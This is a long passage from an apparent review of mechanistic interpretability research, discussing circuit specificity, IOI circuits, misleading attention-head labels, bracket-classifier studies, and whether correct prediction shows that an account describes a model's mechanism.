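People who call something "the addition circuit" usually imply that removing it will harm addition more than other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. The researchers found the circuits on 1,000 examples per task and measured the effect of ablating them on 200 others. For each task they calculated a specificity gap:

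gap = loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits

They used two automatic search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate each part's effect without ablating it. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

| Circuit made of | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

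For circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Most of these circuits would still have passed an ordinary ablation test, because removing them did more damage than removing a random set of parts of the same size and type. A random control can show that a circuit's parts matter, but showing that they matter for this task in particular requires a comparison with another task's circuit.

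Removing a whole circuit didn't isolate its task because the circuits overlapped. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Removing only the components that one circuit had and another lacked didn't isolate the task either, except for addition. There, it removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits were far more specific, but they varied so much between examples that they hardly described the task. Neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. IOI was also an exception to the specificity result, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This would be consistent with attention heads mostly determining which name the model chooses.

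These results don't show that the published IOI circuit is unspecific. The study didn't include GPT-2 small, and MLPs are prominent in the study's circuits, whereas the published circuit contains only heads. But *Talking Heads* found that part of an S-Inhibition Head also affects how well GPT-2 small recalls items from a list, so ablating that head should affect list recall as a side effect.

The study also helps explain Merullo and colleagues' finding that IOI and Colored Objects share most of their heads. Two tasks can share heads because they use the same algorithm or because every task needs those heads. Counting shared heads can't distinguish between these explanations, but the later heads reacted as predicted, which is evidence for a shared algorithm.

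### Heads that look right but don't matter

Researchers often label a head by where it attends, then infer from the label what will happen if the head is removed. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this inference on three models with about a billion active parameters. For IOI, he selected the heads in each model whose attention matched a class from the GPT-2 small account, then replaced their outputs with averages. He compared the results for the two IOI-specific patterns with those for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

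The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation for the random heads in brackets.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name Mover pattern | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-Inhibition pattern | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

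The clearest mismatch between circuit account and ablation result is in Pythia's name-mover heads. One of them attends about 20 times as strongly to the right name as to the subject, so it looks like a textbook Name Mover, but ablating the group raised accuracy slightly, by about as much as ablating random heads might. Xu suggests that earlier layers have already computed the answer and that these heads only attend to it.

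Another possibility is that something compensates for them, as in GPT-2 small. When Xu ablated the name-mover and S-Inhibition heads together, Pythia's accuracy fell by 53 points, while the separate effects add up to only 26. The logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so on average the model gave the subject a higher logit than the indirect object. Ablating each group separately would not have shown how much the model depends on the two together.

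Whether a prediction is right also depends on the measure named in advance. In OLMoE, ablating the S-Inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so a prediction that these heads matter would be wrong by the first measure and right by the second. Accuracy here requires the right name to be more likely than every other token, so it can also rise because words such as "the" become less likely. OLMoE already preferred the right name to the subject on 99.6% of prompts, so fixing that choice can't explain the 26-point rise in accuracy from ablating its previous-token heads.

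Xu reports a baseline in which GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found on very similar sentences. The paper's main results come from other models, but the discrepancy is a reason to repeat those results before relying on the exact numbers.

On another task, the heads with the expected attention pattern lowered accuracy. The prompts stated where two people live and then asked about one of them. Xu chose the five Pythia heads that best matched the pattern of looking up the right city, and ablating them raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Ablating any one of the five alone also raised accuracy, by 13 to 23 points. Four of them attend mainly to the first token, and Xu thinks that what they write there interferes with the task. All five did attend to the right city, but anyone who inferred from this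 that they help with the task would have predicted the wrong sign for each ablation.

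## Does correct prediction show that an account describes the mechanism?

Correct prediction doesn't by itself show that an account describes the mechanism, because incompatible accounts of what happens inside a network can predict the same outputs, and some can even pass the same intervention tests. Some researchers think an account is good enough if it reliably predicts new behaviour. Others want to know the mechanism, partly because they expect that knowledge to remain useful when conditions change.

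### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

The best evidence for treating prediction as a goal of its own comes from the 270 bracket classifiers that Li and colleagues trained. The models had one to three layers and differed in training settings and random seeds. The counting rule and the nesting rule agree on the training strings but disagree on the unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues looked for heads that mark nesting violations, which are positions where more brackets have closed than opened so far. In "())(", the number of opened minus closed brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0 at successive positions, so the third position is a violation. They called a head hierarchical if its attention at the end of a string separated violations from all other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

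Nearly all hierarchical heads were of two kinds. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend to the violations if the string ends on one, and to the other positions if it doesn't.

Among the two- and three-layer models with a hierarchical head, 96% rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head.

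Li and colleagues tested whether the heads carry out the rule by forcing every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier tokens. As expected, models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. Sign-matching heads are therefore evidence that a model follows the nesting rule, even though they interfere with it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

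The heads that predicted the rule were hierarchical on familiar strings, but the interference appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar ones. A quarter of the sign-matching heads changed type between the two classifications, and ablating either type as classified on familiar strings tended to make models follow the nesting rule less. So the heads that predicted the rule aren't exactly the heads that interfere with it. Heads classified on unfamiliar strings are also associated with the nesting rule, though, so a head can still indicate that a model follows a rule even when the head interferes with that rule.

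### What ablations on familiar data miss

Forcing equal attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). An experimenter who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

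Eighteen of the one-layer models show a related problem. They accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues think it is left over from an early stage of training. An account of how these models handle familiar strings could be entirely correct and still omit the rule they follow on unfamiliar ones.

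### How much did looking inside help?

Li and colleagues also tested their predictions on models that weren't used to fit the predictor. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a random model that follows the nesting rule higher than a random model that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor knows | Models with familiar training settings | Models with new training settings |
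|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had seen other models trained with the same settings could predict a model's rule better from those settings than from looking inside it. Attention helped when the settings were new, but general statistics such as the largest attention weight worked as well as the hierarchical heads, so the predictions didn't depend on understanding what the heads track.

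In the second task, 79 somewhat larger models turned statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", these are different verbs, so the model's answer shows which one it moves.

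Fifty-nine of the models had an early head that attends strongly to the main auxiliary. The reported precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply that about 53 of the 79 models moved the main auxiliary in new sentences. Predicting that every model would do this would be right 67% of the time, and predicting it only for models with the head would be right 72% of the time. Ablating these heads changed average accuracy on the new sentences by less than a percentage point, so the heads neither supported the rule nor suppressed it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

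They defend their approach as instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for predicting observations and needn't describe hidden reality. On this view, the traces of nesting in a model's attention need only allow someone to predict its behaviour. They claim to have identified the algorithm, not how the network implements it. The same defence could cover the three-step IOI algorithm, but not the claim that head 9.9 copies "Mary", because that claim is about the implementation.

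### Using the mechanism to catch wrong answers

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) provides the main evidence that causal features predict a model's behavior better than other internal features do. Huang, Tao and colleagues worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to tell its right answers from its wrong ones on altered prompts.

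One of their five tasks was a version of IOI in which the prompt explicitly asks for the name that isn't repeated. According to the account they used, the model works out whether that name came first or second, then outputs the name in that place. They located this position signal in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name. To check an answer to a new prompt, they did the following:

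1. They ran the model on the new prompt and noted whether it answered with the first or the second name.
2. They copied the position signal from that run into the model while it processed a familiar prompt that it normally gets right.
3. They checked whether the model now gave the name in the same place in the familiar prompt.
4. They repeated this with other familiar prompts. The more often the places matched, the more likely the original answer was to be right.

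Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the first name. If its position signal also means "first", copying that signal into a prompt about Mary and John should make the model answer "Mary". If the model answers anything else, its answer to the new prompt probably didn't come from the usual mechanism and is less trustworthy.

On IOI, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when the researchers used the names of ancient Chinese poets. Their method ranked a right answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, compared with at most 76.7% for the model's own confidence. It was the best method for eight of the ten kinds of altered prompt across the five tasks.

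The method uses causal features, but it also has the advantage of incorporating the correct algorithm for the task. A fairer comparison trains the same kind of classifier on different activations. The reported scores averaged 0.78 for activations that carry the causal variable, 0.71 for those at the last token of the prompt, and 0.68 for those outside the causal variable. Causal features still did best on average, but by a smaller margin. On reworded IOI prompts, they did worse than activations outside the causal variable (0.665 compared with 0.749).

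A strong causal effect doesn't guarantee good predictions. Huang and colleagues found that swapping some early-layer activations strongly affected the model's answer, but those activations were poor predictors of its errors. This is probably because the model computes these values correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

### Comparing models or comparing answers

These two studies may seem to contradict each other, but they predict different things from different evidence.

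| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Many small models | Many answers from one model |
| What they predicted | Which rule a model follows | Whether an answer is right |
| Internal evidence | Attention on familiar inputs | Activations on the new input itself |
| What they had to know first | The two candidate rules | The correct algorithm and where the model carries it out |

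A by-product of learning a rule can be a useful sign when some models have it and others don't. Within one model, the same heads are present for every prompt, so their presence can't indicate which prompts the model will fail on. Predicting those failures requires a variable that differs between prompts, and Huang and colleagues found that it helps if that variable also affects the answer.

For GPT-2 small, the approach of Li and colleagues would require training many similar models and testing them on difficult IOI sentences. The approach of Huang and colleagues suits a single model better, but it needs the model's activations and answer before it can judge that answer, and a reader with the written IOI account has neither. The studies show that a network's internals contain information about its behaviour on new inputs, but they do not show whether a written account conveys that information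 to a reader.

### A perfect predictor that explains nothing

A copy of GPT-2 small predicts all of GPT-2 small's answers. It also predicts the effect of every ablation if the experimenter performs the same ablation on the copy. But the copy explains nothing, so even perfect predictive accuracy does not make something an explanation.

A copy of a model fails as an explanation because nobody can follow it, so a test of predictive gain should give the account to a reader and not just score a program. Handing people the weights of GPT-2 small wouldn't improve their predictions. The trained copy of Qwen3-8B that predicted the results of internal patches is a less extreme case, since nobody learned from its success how the patches work.

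Requiring a readable account solves only this problem. A readable account can still predict well while being wrong about the mechanism.

The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in the 1940s that explaining an event and predicting it have the same logical structure. The standard counterexample is a barometer. A falling reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The sign-matching heads are even further from explaining the behaviour they predict, since they work against it.

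Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field so that correct prediction alone doesn't qualify an account as one of its explanations. They require explanations to be causal and mechanistic, and to be about things that really exist inside the model. They also require them to be falsifiable, so prediction is still a necessary test.

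An instrumentalist can point out that an account that predicts correctly is useful for forecasting even if it gets the mechanism wrong. But the mechanism matters to someone who wants to change the model's behavior. For example, an engineer who strengthened the sign-matching heads to make a model respect nesting would probably make it respect nesting less.

### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether a strict enough test would rule out all but one account, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

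They deleted parts of this network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, about 536 per circuit.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 or 0.5 when only one is true, and 0.9 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "true", and AND if the threshold is 0.7.

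Interventions didn't settle the matter either. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. They then replaced those neurons' activations with their values on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways of matching them to neurons. An experimenter who had tested only one algorithm would have had good reason to think it was the right one.

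Larger networks had more rival explanations, but training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. These networks were all tiny, with only two inputs. The researchers also trained a bigger one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The number might not be as large for GPT-2 small, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models to show why.

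### Rival circuits for IOI

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found rival circuits for IOI itself. They used an automatic search that penalizes any connection already in an earlier circuit, and they set everything outside each circuit to zero. Two of the circuits they found in GPT-2 had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the right name above the other on every test prompt. The two circuits shared 96 connections, about 4% of the connections in the two combined. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

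Across 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common. Chen and colleagues argue that these alternative circuits differ from the backup heads in the IOI account because they exist in the normal model, without any ablation.

They also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that such rivals should be common, because components add their contributions together and many different sets of numbers have nearly the same sum. Suppose John starts 5 points ahead of Mary, and six components add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points to Mary's score. The pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 each put Mary 2 points ahead, and no two pairs share a component. A search for the smallest circuit that gives Mary this lead could return any of them. In the full model, all six components contribute and Mary finishes 16 points ahead.

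The example also shows that the evidence is weak. Each pair gives the right name but not the right margin, so none of them is a good substitute for the model. The IOI circuits passed a test that the rule "always IO" would also pass. Nobody has written accounts of these circuits, and two circuits can share few connections and still do much the same thing, so it isn't clear that they carry out different algorithms.

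One circuit with just three connections seems to work differently from the published account. The connections lead from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. On its own, the circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which in the full model attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

A likely explanation is that the circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where head 10.7 attends. Its attention then can't depend on the words, so it probably spreads evenly over the sentence. The head still lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and because "John" appears twice, it lowers the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer because the experimenter has changed what the head does.

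Chen and colleagues also cut these connections in the full model. Cutting any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the connections form a chain, so cutting one should break the chain. The result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

When they searched for circuits without any of the three connections, accuracy on mixed prompts averaged only 52.3%. They found good circuits only by treating the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, as separate tasks. But the correct name comes first in every ABBA prompt, so a circuit that always picked the first name would get them all right. Splitting the task made it easier as well as more specific, which weakens this part of the case against a common core.

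### Which tests tell rivals apart?

A test can distinguish two accounts only if they predict different results. Putting new names in the original templates won't distinguish the three-connection circuit from the published account, because both usually predict "Mary". Repeating Mary's name should distinguish them. If the circuit works by penalizing repetition, it should favor "John" when "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. GPT-2 small still favors "Mary" on average in such prompts, so the circuit would be an incorrect account of the model.

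An intervention on the full model also distinguishes them. If head 10.7 helped the right answer as this circuit suggests, removing its direct effect should reduce Mary's lead. The published account predicts that the lead would increase, and Wang and colleagues' path patching supports it. This test is informative because the rest of the network runs normally. Testing each circuit alone would only show that both can produce the right name.

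Requiring a circuit to match more of the model's behaviour also seems to reduce the number of competing circuits. Chen and colleagues ran the Edge Pruning search several times with two different goals. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. Chen and colleagues think the second goal keeps connections that have little to do with IOI, which would make the circuits overlap more than their IOI mechanisms do. Matching all of the model's probabilities is still a harder test than only picking the right name.

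Harder tests don't always help. In 2026, a series of posts on an online forum compared rival circuits in an even smaller XOR network. Adding noise to the inputs and using inputs far outside the normal range both failed to identify the better of the two leading circuits. In a network trained without noise, one circuit coped better with noisy inputs while another did better outside the normal range. The researchers then intervened on the neurons of the original network:

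| Where they intervened | Activation values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Normal | One circuit matched the network slightly better |
| Inside the circuit | Extreme | Most circuits passed |
| Outside the circuit | Normal | Both leading circuits passed |
| Outside the circuit | Extreme | Every circuit failed |

Only the mildest intervention inside the circuit distinguished the two leading candidates, and only slightly. Extreme values probably pushed the neurons to their limits, where all the circuits behave alike. Extreme values outside the circuit changed the output, even though the circuits excluded those neurons as irrelevant. This is a problem for every candidate, so it doesn't help choose between them.

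Swapping activations between inputs, as Méloux and colleagues did, can also fail to distinguish between rival explanations. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify what it leaves out. Causal scrubbing partly tests for this, because it also randomizes whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle the choice, since having one more neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

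There may also be no need to choose between two accounts that make the same predictions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions but describe the world in different terms. Méloux and colleagues mention them as a reason to think that evidence may not always single out one explanation. A network can also contain two working mechanisms at once, so two accounts can both be right as long as neither claims to describe the only mechanism.

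### The scope defence

Wang and colleagues can answer many criticisms of their account by pointing out that they studied one distribution of sentences. If the account describes what GPT-2 small does on those sentences, its failure on others doesn't refute it. This defense is fair because their paper defines the set of sentences it studies.

The defence doesn't cover all the failures. The sentences in which the word "bone" makes the model choose the wrong name come from the original kind of template, so the account leaves out something that affects the answer within its own scope.

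Limiting the three-step algorithm to the original templates would excuse its failures on other sentences, but on those templates it does no better than "always IO". Only the claims about heads would then add any predictions. Wang and colleagues evidently wanted more than that, since they give predicting behaviour outside the familiar distribution as one reason for studying mechanisms, and they used the circuit to design sentences that would make the model fail. The algorithm as written also applies to any sentence with names in it, so readers can't tell from its wording where it stops being reliable.

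The bracket models provide some support for the defence, because many of their heads behaved differently on unfamiliar strings. An account of such a head could fail on unfamiliar strings and still be true of the familiar ones.

An experimenter can check whether this applies to a particular failure by testing whether the heads still do their described jobs on the prompts where the prediction fails. When an IOI prompt repeats "Mary", the heads that detect repeats still do so, but the account lacks a rule for which repeated name the S-Inhibition Heads respond to. GPT-2 small still uses the same mechanism on these prompts, so the prediction fails because the account's description of that mechanism is incomplete.
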